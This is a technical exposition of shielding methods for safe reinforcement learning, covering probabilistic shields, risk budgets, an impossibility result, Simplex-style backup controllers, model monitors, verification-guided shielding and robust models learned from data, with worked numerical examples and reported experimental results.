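The sum is the risk of action $a$ if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows $a$ if this risk is at most $\varepsilon$. The algorithm computes $x_1$ for all states, then $x_2$, and so on. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

Suppose a drone is in a narrow gap between two buildings. If it flies on, it crashes with a probability of 5% and otherwise reaches open air, where it is safe. If it hovers, it crashes with a probability of 2% and otherwise remains in the gap.

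| Horizon | Risk of flying on | Risk of hovering | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 5% | 3.96% | 3.96% |
| 3 | 5% | 5.88% | 5% |

The second row follows from the first, since hovering now has a crash probability of $0.02 + 0.98 \cdot 0.02 = 0.0396$. With a horizon of 2 and a limit of 4%, the shield blocks the drone from flying on and lets it hover indefinitely. After 20 steps of hovering, the probability that it has crashed is 33%. With a horizon of 3 and a limit of 5%, the shield blocks hovering and lets the drone leave.

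The horizon can't be infinite, however. If every step carries a risk of one in 10,000, a violation is certain in the long run, so a shield with an infinite horizon couldn't allow any action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes.

With a horizon of 3 and a limit of 4%, neither action in the gap is acceptable. A worst-case shield never lets the agent reach a state with no acceptable action, but a probabilistic shield only limits the average risk over possible outcomes. If some action takes the drone into the gap with a probability of 40% and into open air otherwise, its risk is at most $0.4 \cdot 0.05 = 0.02$, so the shield allows it. If the drone ends up in the gap, it needs a fallback, such as landing or taking the least risky action.

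### The windy grid

The second drone demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows how such a shield affects learning when each cell has a 5% chance of a gust. Könighofer and her co-authors trained one agent without a shield and three with pre-shields. The pre-shields all had a horizon of 20 steps, and their limits were 0, 3% and 5%.

Agents with lower limits violated the safety rule less often during training. The unshielded agent settled on the shortest and narrowest route between the buildings, which has a relatively high risk of collision. The agents with limits of 3% and 5% also flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. Only the agent with a limit of 0 took the long way round.

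The agents with limits of 3% and 5% also learned faster than the other two and ended with higher rewards. A shield can only take options away, so an unshielded agent that learned perfectly would have earned at least as much. The shields evidently helped by removing bad routes from the search. The published curves count violations over all of training, so they don't show whether the risk of a single flight stayed below 3% or 5%, and the shield's rule doesn't guarantee this.

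### How permitted risks add up

In an example from the same article, an agent passes through four states. In each state it can choose action A, which is harmless, or action B, which causes a violation with probability 0.1. The specification allows a total risk of 0.1 over the four steps.

In the first state, B has a risk of exactly 0.1, because the agent could choose A from then on. The shield therefore allows it. If the agent survives, it faces the same calculation in the second state, and the shield allows B again. An agent that chooses B every time violates the specification with probability

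$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34$$

In 1,000 runs, that is about 344 violations, while the specification permits 100. The shield compared each action with the limit correctly, but every comparison was based on the assumption that later actions would be cautious, and they were not.

Könighofer and her co-authors present this example themselves and prefer the local rule to two alternatives. A shield could allow B only if the agent hasn't used it before. "Permissive policies" work this way, but they tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and they restrict an agent because of risks it has already survived. A shield could also block B altogether, but in other environments this would often block every action even though safe policies exist.

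Whether that is reasonable depends on the purpose of the limit. The local rule suits an operator who wants the drone to always have a way home with a crash risk of at most 10%. An aviation authority that permits one crash in ten flights needs a different rule, because it counts all flights, including those that crashed when the drone took an earlier risk.

### Comparing each action with the safest one

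Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, avoid a fixed limit. In some states every action is dangerous, and a fixed limit would block them all. Their shield compares each action's risk $r(a)$ with the risk $r_{\min}$ of the safest available action, and allows $a$ if

$$\delta \cdot r(a) \leq r_{\min}$$

where $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\delta = 1$ only the safest actions pass, at $\delta = 0.5$ an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one, and at $\delta = 0$ everything passes. The safest action always passes, so the agent never runs out of options. The designer can also lower $\delta$ during operation if the agent stops making progress.

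In tests on Pac-Man, the shield looked ten steps ahead, and results were measured over the first 300 games of training. On a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts, the share rose only from 1% to 7%. On the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent won almost no games with or without the shield, although the shield raised its average score from −129 to 340. A shield that looks ten steps ahead can save Pac-Man from a nearby ghost but can't keep several ghosts from encircling him. In a simulated warehouse, where a forklift has to avoid other forklifts, shielding the eight crossings closest to the exit raised the share of successful runs from 16% to 71%.

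These are large improvements, but the shield does not limit the total risk. Jansen and colleagues note that a sequence of bad choices may still violate the specification with high probability. In an example from Heck and colleagues, an agent takes three steps. In each of the first two, it can choose between a harmless action and one that fails with probability 0.1. The third step fails with probability 0.1 whatever the agent does. The lowest possible risk is therefore 10%, and the highest is $1 - 0.9^3$, or 27.1%.

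In the first step, the risky action has a risk of $0.1 + 0.9 \cdot 0.1 = 0.19$, compared with 0.1 for the harmless one. At $\delta = 0.5$ the shield allows the risky action, since $0.5 \cdot 0.19$ is below 0.1. The numbers are the same in the second step, so the agent can take both risky actions, for a total risk of 27.1%. At $\delta = 0.53$ the shield blocks both. If the specification allows a total risk of 20%, the agent could take one risky action and stay within the limit, at 19%, but no value of $\delta$ produces a shield that allows exactly one.

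The rule is also awkward when some action carries no risk. Then $r_{\min}$ is zero and, unless $\delta$ is also zero, the shield blocks every action with any risk, however small, exactly as a worst-case shield would. In the four-step example, it would never allow B.

### Why no shield can do everything

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a worst-case shield makes every agent safe and never interferes with one that was already safe. Heck and colleagues ask whether a shield can have both properties when the specification permits some risk. They call a policy safe if its total probability of a violation, measured from the start, is at most $\nu$. They prove that for every $\nu$ strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state environment in which no shield has both properties.

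The proof is short. Let $\nu$ be 0.5. The environment begins by sending the agent left or right, each with probability 0.5. On either side, the agent can choose a harmless action or a fatal one, which leads to a violation with certainty. There are four ways to behave:

| If sent left | If sent right | Total risk | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmless | harmless | 0 | yes |
| fatal | harmless | 0.5 | yes |
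| harmless | fatal | 0.5 | yes |
| fatal | fatal | 1 | no |

Suppose the environment sends the agent left and the agent chooses the fatal action. If the shield blocks this action, it interferes with the policy in the second row, which is safe. If the shield allows it, the shield must block the fatal action on the right, because otherwise it would leave the policy in the last row unchanged. But then it interferes with the policy in the third row, which is also safe. In either case, the shield lacks one of the two properties.

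The limit applies to both sides together, but the shield only ever observes one of them. When the agent chooses the fatal action on the left, whether the shield should allow it depends on what the agent would have done on the right. A longer memory doesn't help, because it records only what happened. Seeing the agent's exact probabilities for its current choice, which Heck and colleagues allow, doesn't help either. The shield would need to have the agent's whole policy in advance.

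The same argument works for other limits after a small change to the environment. For a limit of 0.1, the agent enters the two-sided part with probability 0.2 and otherwise finishes safely. The total risk is then at most 0.1 exactly when the risk in the two-sided part is at most 0.5. At $\nu = 0$ the conflict disappears, because the shield can block the fatal action on both sides without interfering with any safe policy, and at $\nu = 1$ the shield does not need to block anything.

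The theorem doesn't rule out environments in which the two properties are compatible. In the three-step example, an agent that doesn't choose at random has only one way to survive to the next step, so a shield can add up the risks along that path and stop the agent before the total exceeds the limit.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

To decide whether to allow an action, a shield must assume something about the branches that it doesn't observe. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as safely as possible there. It keeps a running total of the extra risk that the agent has taken:

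$$\sum_k \Pr(s_0 \ldots s_k)\,\bigl(x(s_k, a_k) - x(s_k)\bigr)$$

Here $x(s_k)$ is the lowest achievable risk from the state at step $k$ over an unbounded horizon, $x(s_k, a_k)$ is the risk after the action chosen there, and the factor in front is the probability of reaching that state by this path. The shield allows an action as long as the total is at most $\nu - x(s_0)$, the difference between the limit and the lowest achievable risk from the initial state.

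In the three-step example with $\nu = 0.2$, the agent can take on $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$ of extra risk. The first risky action adds $0.19 - 0.1 = 0.09$, so the shield allows it. The second would add another $0.9 \cdot 0.09 = 0.081$ and bring the extra risk to 0.171, so the shield blocks it. The agent's total risk is then 19%, which no value of $\delta$ could achieve.

The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but its safety guarantee is weaker. In any single run, the choices it allows match those of some safe policy, but different runs may match different policies. In the two-sided environment, the fatal action on either side adds 0.5 to the total, which is just within the limit. The shield therefore allows an agent to choose the fatal action on both sides, and such an agent fails with certainty.

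The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as dangerously as possible in the branches it doesn't observe. This makes every policy safe, but the shield may block any choice that is still consistent with some unsafe policy. In the three-step example, the highest possible risk starts at 27.1%, and the agent has to reduce it to 20% before the shield lets it take risks. If the agent chooses the harmless action first, the highest possible risk drops to 19%, so the shield allows any action in the second step. Taking the risk first and being careful later would also give a total of 19%, but the shield blocks this at the first step. In the two-sided environment, the pessimistic shield never allows the fatal action.

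### Saturated shields

A saturated shield makes every policy safe, but would stop doing so if it let any further policy through unchanged. In the two-sided environment, one saturated shield allows the fatal action on the left and blocks it on the right, and another does the reverse. If agents can choose at random, there is also a saturated shield for each $p$ between 0 and 1 that lets the agent choose the fatal action with probability up to $p$ on the left and up to $1 - p$ on the right.

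Heck and colleagues prove that every MDP has a saturated shield for every limit, but the proof gives no algorithm for finding one, so they construct approximations. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through a list of choices an agent has made, each recorded with the history that led to it. For each choice, they calculate the highest risk any agent could reach if the shield also allowed it. If that risk is within the limit, the shield allows the choice. Every intermediate shield makes all policies safe, and the sequence approaches a saturated shield. The order of the list matters, because allowing a useless risk early can leave too little allowance for a valuable one later.

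The list can come from old log files, which gives an offline shield, or the shield can collect it during operation, which gives an online shield. An online shield blocks a new risky choice the first time and may allow it from the next run onwards. Allowing it in the same run would be unsafe. In the two-sided environment, a shield that updates immediately would allow the fatal action on the left in a run that goes left. In a run that goes right, it would start from the same blank list and allow the fatal action on the right. The agent would then fail in every run, even though each update looked safe.

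Heck and colleagues compared their shields on four environments, the largest of which has 87,000 states. The results below are for agents that pursue reward and ignore safety. Each pair gives the probability of a violation and the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed. The "fixed margin" shield is a variant of Jansen and colleagues' rule that adds a constant to the safest action's risk instead of multiplying that risk by one.

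| Environment | Limit | Risk without shield | Worst-case | Fixed margin | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with pit | 10% | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 2% | 10.0%, 20% | 10.0%, 20% |
| Power management | 5% | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 4.7%, 84% | 5.0%, 85% |
| Drone, small grid | 20% | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 54% | 20.0%, 66% |
| Drone, large grid | 20% | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 19.7%, 73% | 20.0%, 74% |

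The fixed margin shield often interferes too much or too little. In the corridor it behaves like the worst-case shield, and in the next two rows it allows nearly every action and exceeds the limit. In the last row it has a lower risk and interferes less than the online and offline shields, but its rule doesn't guarantee that result. The online and offline shields stay within the limit by construction. The online figures are slightly imprecise because they come from simulations.

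Among the new shields, the pessimistic one was as restrictive as the worst-case shield, and the optimistic one was no better than the fixed margin. The constructed shields did poorly with an agent that acts at random. On the small drone grid with a limit of 20%, they allowed 72% of its actions, the same as the worst-case shield. This is probably because they allow a choice only after a particular history, which a random agent rarely repeats. A version that ignores the history allowed 81% of the random agent's actions, at a risk of 2.7%, but only 24% of the reward-seeking agent's actions on the same grid.

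The constructed shields are practical to run at this scale. The online shield handled 700 to 1,800 decisions per second, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the worst-case shield. No shield needed more than 500 megabytes of additional memory. In most cases, the offline shield was close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 recorded steps.

### Giving the agent a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent decide where to spend the permitted risk. They add a number $q$ to every state, which is the highest probability of a violation that the agent may still incur from there. At the start, $q$ equals the overall limit. Whenever the agent chooses an action $a$, it must also assign a budget $q(s')$ to every state $s'$ that might come next, subject to two conditions:

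$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, q(s') \leq q \quad \text{and} \quad q(s') \geq x(s')$$

The average of the new budgets can't exceed the current one, and no state may receive less than its lowest achievable risk $x(s')$. The second condition ensures that the agent always has an acceptable action in the next state.

In the four-step example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.1. If it chooses B, it reaches the unsafe state with probability 0.1. That state has a risk of 1 and so needs a budget of 1, which uses up $0.1 \cdot 1 = 0.1$ of the starting budget. The safe next state therefore gets a budget of 0, and the agent must choose A from then on. With a starting budget of 0.19, it could choose B twice.

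The general guarantee follows by the same argument as for Kong and colleagues' certificates. The budget never rises on average and equals 1 at every unsafe state, so the probability that the agent ever reaches an unsafe state is at most its starting budget. Their proof covers one trained controller, while the proof here covers every policy that respects the budgets, including the poor ones an agent tries early in training.

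This is consistent with Heck and colleagues' theorem, even though the agent can also follow any safe policy. In the two-sided environment with a limit of 0.5, the budgets for left and right may add up to 1. The agent can take the fatal action on the left by giving that side a budget of 1 and the right side 0, or do the reverse, but it can't take the fatal action on both sides.

Heck and colleagues' theorem still holds because it concerns shields that receive only the agent's current choice of action. Here the agent supplies the missing information by committing to a budget for each side before the environment sends it left or right, and the shield only has to enforce that commitment. Each way of dividing the budget corresponds to one of the saturated shields above. A budget of $p$ for the left and $1 - p$ for the right lets the agent choose the fatal action with probability $p$ on the left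 and $1 - p$ on the right. With a constructed shield, the order of the recorded choices determines the division, whereas an agent with a budget can learn which division earns the most reward.

Such a shield makes learning harder, because the agent has to learn how to assign risk budgets as well as how to act, in a state space that now includes a continuous number. An existing policy that outputs only ordinary actions can't use the shield until someone retrains it or writes a rule for dividing the budget. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the best policy under the shield is also the best among all safe policies, provided that the values $x(s)$ are exact. In practice their algorithm slightly overestimates these values, because an underestimate could break the guarantee. The overestimates can reduce the reward, but if some policy has a risk strictly below the limit, this loss shrinks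 to zero as they approach the true values.

They tested the method with the learning algorithm PPO on six small tasks, with limits between 0.1% and 5%. The largest task, a version of Pac-Man, has over 100,000 safety-relevant states even without the coins. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training on every task, and it earned close to the maximum on the four grid worlds with a fixed goal reward. It usually learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded agent. It learned much more slowly on two grids where the direct route runs past lava, because it had to find a detour that the unshielded agent ignored.

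PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), two standard algorithms that learn to respect a limit without a shield, kept to the limits but failed to earn good rewards. Such strict limits may be unusually hard for them. When Hamel-De le Court and colleagues raised the limit to 50%, CPO found a roughly optimal policy on two of the simpler tasks, though it took much longer than the shielded agent.

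A limit of 1% applies to each run separately. An agent that trains for 10,000 runs may cause up to 100 violations on average without breaking the guarantee, which is harmless in a simulator but probably not with real drones. The limit can also be exceeded if the model underestimates the probability of failure. If action B in the four-step example fails with probability 0.15, an agent that uses its whole budget on it once has a risk of 15%, although the shield calculates 10%. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by computing shields from sets of possible probabilities.

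## Where does shielding stand among the approaches to verified AI?

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* classes shielding as "a particular approach toward verified artificial intelligence" because shields come with formal guarantees. The approach is unusual because nobody verifies the learned component. The label fits some of the verified AI programme's five challenges better than others.

Shielding is best suited to the difficulty of modelling a system that learns. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* says verifiers should either account for future changes in the learner or repeat their work as it changes. A shield accounts for these changes crudely, by covering every learner, so its guarantee still holds after retraining.

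Shielding does not make environment modelling easier. A shield depends on the quality of its environment model $E$ and its specification $\Phi$, whereas a robustness proof for an image classifier needs no model of traffic. If $E$ lets the surrounding cars do anything, the shield keeps the car parked. Specification becomes somewhat easier, because only the safety rules have to be formal. Computation still has a problem of scale, but it now comes from the number of states in the environment instead of the number of units in the network.

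For the last challenge, building systems that are correct by construction, the white paper calls for a design method that combines design-time and run-time verification. A shield does this, since a program computes it before deployment and it then acts at every step. The white paper also calls for monitoring whether the environment still behaves as $E$ allows, which a plain shield doesn't do.

### Changing the reward, limiting the cost, blocking the action

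Within reinforcement learning, shielding has two main alternatives. Designers can change the reward so that unsafe behaviour lowers the agent's total reward, or they can give the agent a second quantity, called a cost, that it must keep low.

Suppose a drone loses 1 point for every minute of flight and 100 points for a crash. A shortcut that saves six minutes at a 5% risk of crashing gains 6 points and loses 5 on average, so a drone that learns perfectly will take it. A penalty of 200 would deter it from this shortcut, but not from one that saves 11 minutes at the same risk. No finite penalty is equivalent to a ban on crashing, and a very large one may teach the drone not to take off. The drone also has to crash a few times to learn about the penalty.

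With a cost constraint, the designer states the acceptable risk directly. If $R$ is the total reward of a flight and $C$ is 1 when the drone crashes and 0 otherwise, the agent should

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \leq d$$

where $d = 0.01$ permits a crash in 1% of flights. A common algorithm trains the agent on $R - \lambda C$ and raises the weight $\lambda$ whenever the measured cost exceeds $d$. The designer no longer has to guess the right penalty, but the algorithm estimates the cost from flights that have already happened. Early policies can exceed the limit, and the final one meets it only as far as the estimates and the learning are accurate. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call such methods heuristic for this reason.

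A worst-case shield gives the same guarantee throughout training and afterward. Unlike the other two methods, it needs a model of the environment.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares agents whose actions pass through a provably safe filter with baseline agents in two environments. The filtered agents never violated the specification as long as the conditions of the proof held, while the baselines still violated it after their learning had converged. The filtered agents learned about as fast as the baselines, or faster, and did best when penalised for each corrected action. But in Alshiekh and colleagues' 15-by-9 grid, only an agent without such penalties found the optimal path, so there is no general rule about whether to penalise corrections.

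Constrained algorithms can stay within strict limits in practice, as they did in Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' tests, but we have no basis for expecting this before the first flight. Constrained learning also combines easily with shielding. An agent that learns under a cost constraint behind a shield will propose fewer actions that the shield has to block.

### Supervisors and backup controllers

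Control engineers overrode untrusted controllers long before anyone shielded a learning agent. Supervisory control theory, which dates from the 1980s, deals with systems that change through discrete events, such as production lines. A supervisor can disable some events, such as starting a machine, but not others, such as the machine breaking down. If a breakdown during a job would violate the specification, the supervisor must prevent the job from starting. An algorithm computes the supervisor from a model of the system, so the proof concerns the supervisor and the model. The supervisor disables events that could lead to a violation, and the controller chooses among the rest. A pre-shield is a supervisor of this kind, with a learning agent as the controller.

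The Simplex architecture has a verified backup controller instead of a list of allowed actions. In its usual form, described in *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), an unverified advanced controller normally runs the system. A decision module checks the state at regular intervals and, if a violation could be close, switches to a slower but certified safe controller. The unverified controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) opens with an F-16 whose student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, too fast for a human backup to take over.

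SOTER is a programming framework for building robots this way. Its decision module runs once every $\Delta$ seconds and switches to the safe controller if any sequence of commands could take the robot out of the safe set within $2\Delta$ seconds. It has to check two periods ahead because the next check comes one period later, and the safe controller must still have time to act after that.

This rule is more cautious than a shield. In the invented example of a car driving towards a wall, suppose that a period lasts one step and the safe controller always brakes. At speed 2, two steps of acceleration cover $3 + 4 = 7$ metres and leave the car at speed 4, where it needs another 7 metres to stay safe. At speed 2, the decision module therefore takes over whenever the car is less than 14 metres from the wall, even if the advanced controller was about to brake. The shield allows all three actions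 from 7 metres at that speed, because it checks each proposed action before the car carries it out.

Desai and colleagues prove that the robot stays in the safe set without proving anything about the advanced controller. Their proof requires the safe controller to keep the robot in the safe set indefinitely from any state in it. They also define a smaller "safer" set, from which no controller could take the robot out of the safe set within $2\Delta$, and return control to the advanced controller once the robot is inside it. Most earlier designs provided for switching to the backup but not for switching back. A further condition, that the safe controller always eventually returns the robot to the safer set, isn't necessary for safety, but without it the robot can get stuck. The invented car would violate this condition, because if it stopped 3 metres from the wall, it would brake there for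 ever.

SOTER mostly worked well on a simulated drone. Flying a set route took 10 seconds with the advanced controller alone (which sometimes hit obstacles), 24 with the safe controller alone, and 14 with SOTER switching between them. Desai and colleagues then simulated 104 hours of flight, about 1,500 kilometres. Safe controllers took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times, and the advanced controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time. The drone also crashed 34 times. Each time, the decision module had switched correctly, but the operating system didn't run the safe controller in time. The proof assumes that each controller runs on schedule, which an ordinary operating system doesn't guarantee, so the model behind the proof has to include the computer as well as the drone's surroundings. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system would prevent the crashes,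 but no one has tested this.

### Noticing when the model is wrong

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) introduces justified speculative control, which adds the check on the environment that a plain shield lacks. A person uses a theorem prover to prove that a controller is safe for any number of steps in a model made of differential equations. The controller permits several actions per state, so a learning agent can choose among them.

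The software then derives two monitors with their own correctness proofs. The controller monitor checks whether a proposed action is permitted. The model monitor compares what just happened with what the equations predict. If a car accelerates at rate $a$ for $t$ seconds, its speed should have risen by $at$, and the monitor returns "false" if it didn't. The agent may choose only permitted actions until the model monitor returns "false", after which it may choose any action.

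Fulton and Platzer's agent lifts the restrictions on its actions when the model turns out to be false, because the list of safe actions came from that model and an action on the list may be no safer than one that isn't. Simplex can switch from an untrustworthy controller to a backup, but the backup also depends on the model. Fulton and Platzer's agent instead tries to learn how to recover. In a variant, it receives a reward for returning to states where the model fits.

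They tested the method on a simulated car that has to follow another car without hitting it or losing it. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned policies from 12,848 starting states:

| | Crashed | Lost the car ahead | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, with monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Accurate model, plain learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Disturbed car, with monitors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
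| Disturbed car, plain learning | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

In the disturbed version, the gap between the cars shrinks by two units with a probability of 5%, which the model doesn't allow for. Five crashes instead of 10,561 is a striking difference, although the learning algorithm was very simple. But the safe policy lost the car ahead from 96% of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer write that their agent fell behind less often than the plain learner, but by their own figures it fell behind more often. The variant with the extra reward made little difference, only reducing the crashes from 41 to 34 even when the disturbance had a probability of 50%.

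Control-barrier filters are the continuous counterpart of a post-shield. They use a function $B$ like the one in a barrier certificate, but the designer proves that every safe state has some acceptable command, rather than that one particular controller is safe. Take the invented robot that must stay near a line, let a controller set its velocity $u$ directly, and let $B(x) = x^2 - 2.25$ as before. The filter accepts a velocity if $B$ rises no faster than $-B$:

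$$2xu \leq 2.25 - x^2$$

At 1 metre from the line, the robot may move outwards at up to 0.625 metres per second, and at 1.5 metres it may not move outwards at all. If the network commands 1 metre per second when the robot is 1 metre from the line, the filter substitutes the nearest acceptable value, 0.625. The correction starts small and grows as the robot approaches the boundary, whereas a backup controller takes over completely. However, someone has to find a suitable $B$, which is harder when the motors are weak and the robot carries momentum.

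### Shielding beside proof and search

The methods for checking a learned system differ in what they examine and in what they take on trust:

| | Network verification | Closed-loop proof | Falsification | Shielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object checked | one network on a set of inputs | network together with an environment model | individual runs of the whole system | allowed actions in an environment model |
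| Time of check | before deployment | before deployment | before deployment | before deployment, then enforced at every step |
| Taken on trust | that the inputs and the property matter | environment model, specification | simulator, specification | environment model, specification, the state reported at run time |
| After retraining | verify again | prove again | search again | nothing to redo |
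| Main limit on scale | units that may be active or inactive | state variables and number of decisions | time per simulation | states of the environment model |

A company that updates its policy every week would base its choice mainly on the row on retraining. A company that installs a small controller in a device and never changes it might prefer a closed-loop proof, because once the proof is complete, the controller runs without an extra component that could slow it down or be scheduled too late.

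Shields can slow a system down considerably. Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 agents on each of two navigation tasks and selected the five best for each. In Particle World, where an agent moves around a simple two-dimensional space, a full shield multiplied the computing time by 31 to 40, partly because they had encoded 1,000 logical formulas in it. The shield changed only 5% to 11% of the actions, so most of the added computation went into checking actions that it left unchanged.

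The agents weren't safe without the shield either. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but a verifier found inputs on which each of them would. A hundred trials without a collision can't rule out a collision rate of nearly 3%. In another test without a shield, the agents collided at rates between 0.2% and 0.6%.

### Verify where possible, shield the rest

Corsi and colleagues address the problem with verification-guided shielding, which finds out in advance where the agent needs a shield. A sampling program divides the possible inputs into regions and tests points in each one. If the agent's network makes a mistake at any of those points, the program either splits the region further or marks it unsafe. Otherwise, it marks the region provisionally safe. The verifier Marabou then tries to prove that the network makes no mistakes anywhere in the provisionally safe regions, and those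 where it finds a counterexample join the unsafe ones.

This left about 60,000 small unsafe regions in Particle World, and searching them all at every step would take time. A clustering algorithm therefore merges them into fewer, larger regions. These cover every unsafe state but may also include some safe ones, where the shield will run unnecessarily. Corsi and colleagues also tried to compress the list into a single logical formula, but this ran slightly slower and they left it out of the final comparison. During operation, the agent acts without the shield in the regions proven safe and with it everywhere else.

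| | Full shield, computing time | Guided shield, computing time | Share of steps with shield active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31–40 times | 13–22 times | 29–45% |
| Mapless Navigation | 4.4–4.8 times | 1.5–3.6 times | 1–62% |

In Mapless Navigation, a robot finds its way through an unknown arena using only its own sensors. Three of the five agents needed the shield in less than 4% of steps. But Corsi and colleagues skipped Marabou here to save time and relied on the sampling program, which gives only probabilistic assurance. The largest savings, up to 71%, therefore lack the formal guarantee. In Particle World, where they ran Marabou, the savings were 41% to 65%, and verification took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per agent on a 160-processor cluster.

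The combination loses part of shielding's appeal because the map of safe regions is valid for only one set of weights. After retraining, the verifier has to start again, but the shield can run at every step until the new map is ready.

The verifier must also check the rule that the shield enforces, which is that the network's action keeps the hypothetical car in the winning region. If it checked only for crashes in the next step, it could approve a network that accelerates the car into a state where braking can no longer prevent a crash, and the shield would stay off.

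### Contained or verified?

A sceptic could say that shielding contains a system rather than verifying it. At every step, the network could propose an action that would cause a collision, and the proof would still be valid, so the proof evidently establishes nothing about the network.

The best reply is that verification means checking whether $S \parallel E \models \Phi$, where $S$ is the whole system and not just the network. In the braking example, $S$ also included the controller and the brakes, and a designer is free to add a shield. A proof that the enlarged $S$ satisfies $\Phi$ in $E$ is then a proof about the system people will use. It depends on $E$ and $\Phi$ as much as a closed-loop proof for an unshielded network does.

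For $\Phi$ itself this reply seems right. But people want more from a system than $\Phi$, and a shield can hide how bad the network is. Behind Kim and colleagues' collision rules, even a policy without sensor data never crashed the robot, although it often failed to reach the target. Containment also provides no backup if $E$ is wrong. A network that has always relied on a shield may never have learned to keep its distance, a habit that might still protect it on a road that the model doesn't cover. Verification-guided shielding partly answers the sceptic, because in Particle World the agents' own decisions were provably safe in more than half of the steps.

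Shielding doesn't work for tasks where no environment model specifies which outputs are harmful. For example, if a network labels X-ray images as "tumour" or "no tumour", whether a label is harmful depends on the patient. If a program could determine from the image which label to block, the hospital could use that program as its classifier. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point about vision systems. A shield can keep an agent out of every state marked "collision", but it can't ensure that the agent has recognised an object correctly. A designer could send every scan with an uncertain score to a doctor, but that rule would miss scans that the network labels wrongly with high confidence.

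## What is left of a guarantee when the environment model is learned or wrong?

A shield's proof covers only what the environment model allows, and one small omission can lead to a crash. The invented car driving towards a wall is $d$ metres away from it and moves $v$ metres per step. Before each move, the car brakes, holds its speed or accelerates. Suppose the road can carry the car one metre further in any step in which it moves, and the shield's model leaves this out.

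At $d = 4$ and $v = 2$, the shield allows the car to hold its speed. According to the model, the car will reach $d = 2$, where it can still brake in time. If the car slips, it reaches $d = 1$ instead and hits the wall even if it then brakes. If it doesn't slip, it does reach $d = 2$, but it has to move another metre while braking, and a slip on that metre also takes it into the wall. If every moving step brings a slip with probability $p$, the car crashes with probability

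$$p + (1 - p)\,p = 1 - (1 - p)^2$$

which is about 2% when $p$ is 1%.

A designer who knew about the slips could include them in the game, and the shield would then allow only braking at this point. The problem is harder when the designer doesn't know how slippery the road is and has to learn this from data.

### What 300 steps without a slip prove

Suppose a test driver records 300 moving steps and no slips. This record supports only an upper bound, that $p$ is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. A road with $p = 1\%$ would produce no slips in 300 steps about 5% of the time, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. Estimating $p$ as zero would reproduce the faulty shield. The 95% confidence means that if many drivers tested many roads and calculated their bounds this way, at most 5% of the bounds would be too low.

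A slip probability of 1% per step still allows a lot of slipping. Over 100 independent steps, the chance of at least one slip can be as high as

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

This isn't the probability of a crash, because a slip does no harm when the car has room to spare.

A full model needs a bound for every transition, and all the bounds must hold at once. The usual solution divides the permitted error among them. In a model with 1,000 uncertain transitions, an overall error of 5% leaves 0.005% for each, and the 300 clean steps then show only that $p$ is at most 3.2%. The choice of statistical method affects the bound more than this division does. Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler and cruder than the calculation above, gives an upper bound of 7% for the single transition and would need about 15,000 clean steps to reach 1%.

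All this assumes that the designer considered the possibility of slips. If nobody knows which transitions exist, no amount of data can exclude one that is rare enough. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore assumes either that the designer knows the model's graph (which next states each action can lead to) or that every transition has at least some known minimum probability. If that minimum is 2%, then 300 steps without a slip are good evidence that slips cannot happen, because a slippery road would produce such a run with probability at most $0.98^{300}$, or about 0.002. With a minimum of 0.5%, that probability could be as high as 22%.

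### Shielding against a set of models

A robust MDP has a set $\mathcal{P}(s, a)$ of possible probability distributions for each state and action, instead of a single distribution. The agent chooses the action, and an adversary chooses the distribution from the set. The lowest risk that the agent can achieve is 1 in unsafe states and otherwise satisfies

$$x(s) = \min_a \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s, a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\, x(s')$$

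If every set contains one distribution, the model is an ordinary MDP. If every set contains all distributions over the possible next states, the model is the two-player game of a worst-case shield. Data shrinks the sets, which moves the model from the game towards the MDP.

After 300 clean steps, the set for the car contains every $p$ from 0 to 1%. Under the worst $p$ in the set, holding at $d = 4$ and $v = 2$ has a risk of about 2%, so a shield with a limit of 1% blocks it. After 600 clean steps, the upper bound on $p$ is 0.5%, the worst-case risk of holding drops just below 1%, and the shield allows it. The shield has become more permissive because the designer knows more about the road, which hasn't changed.

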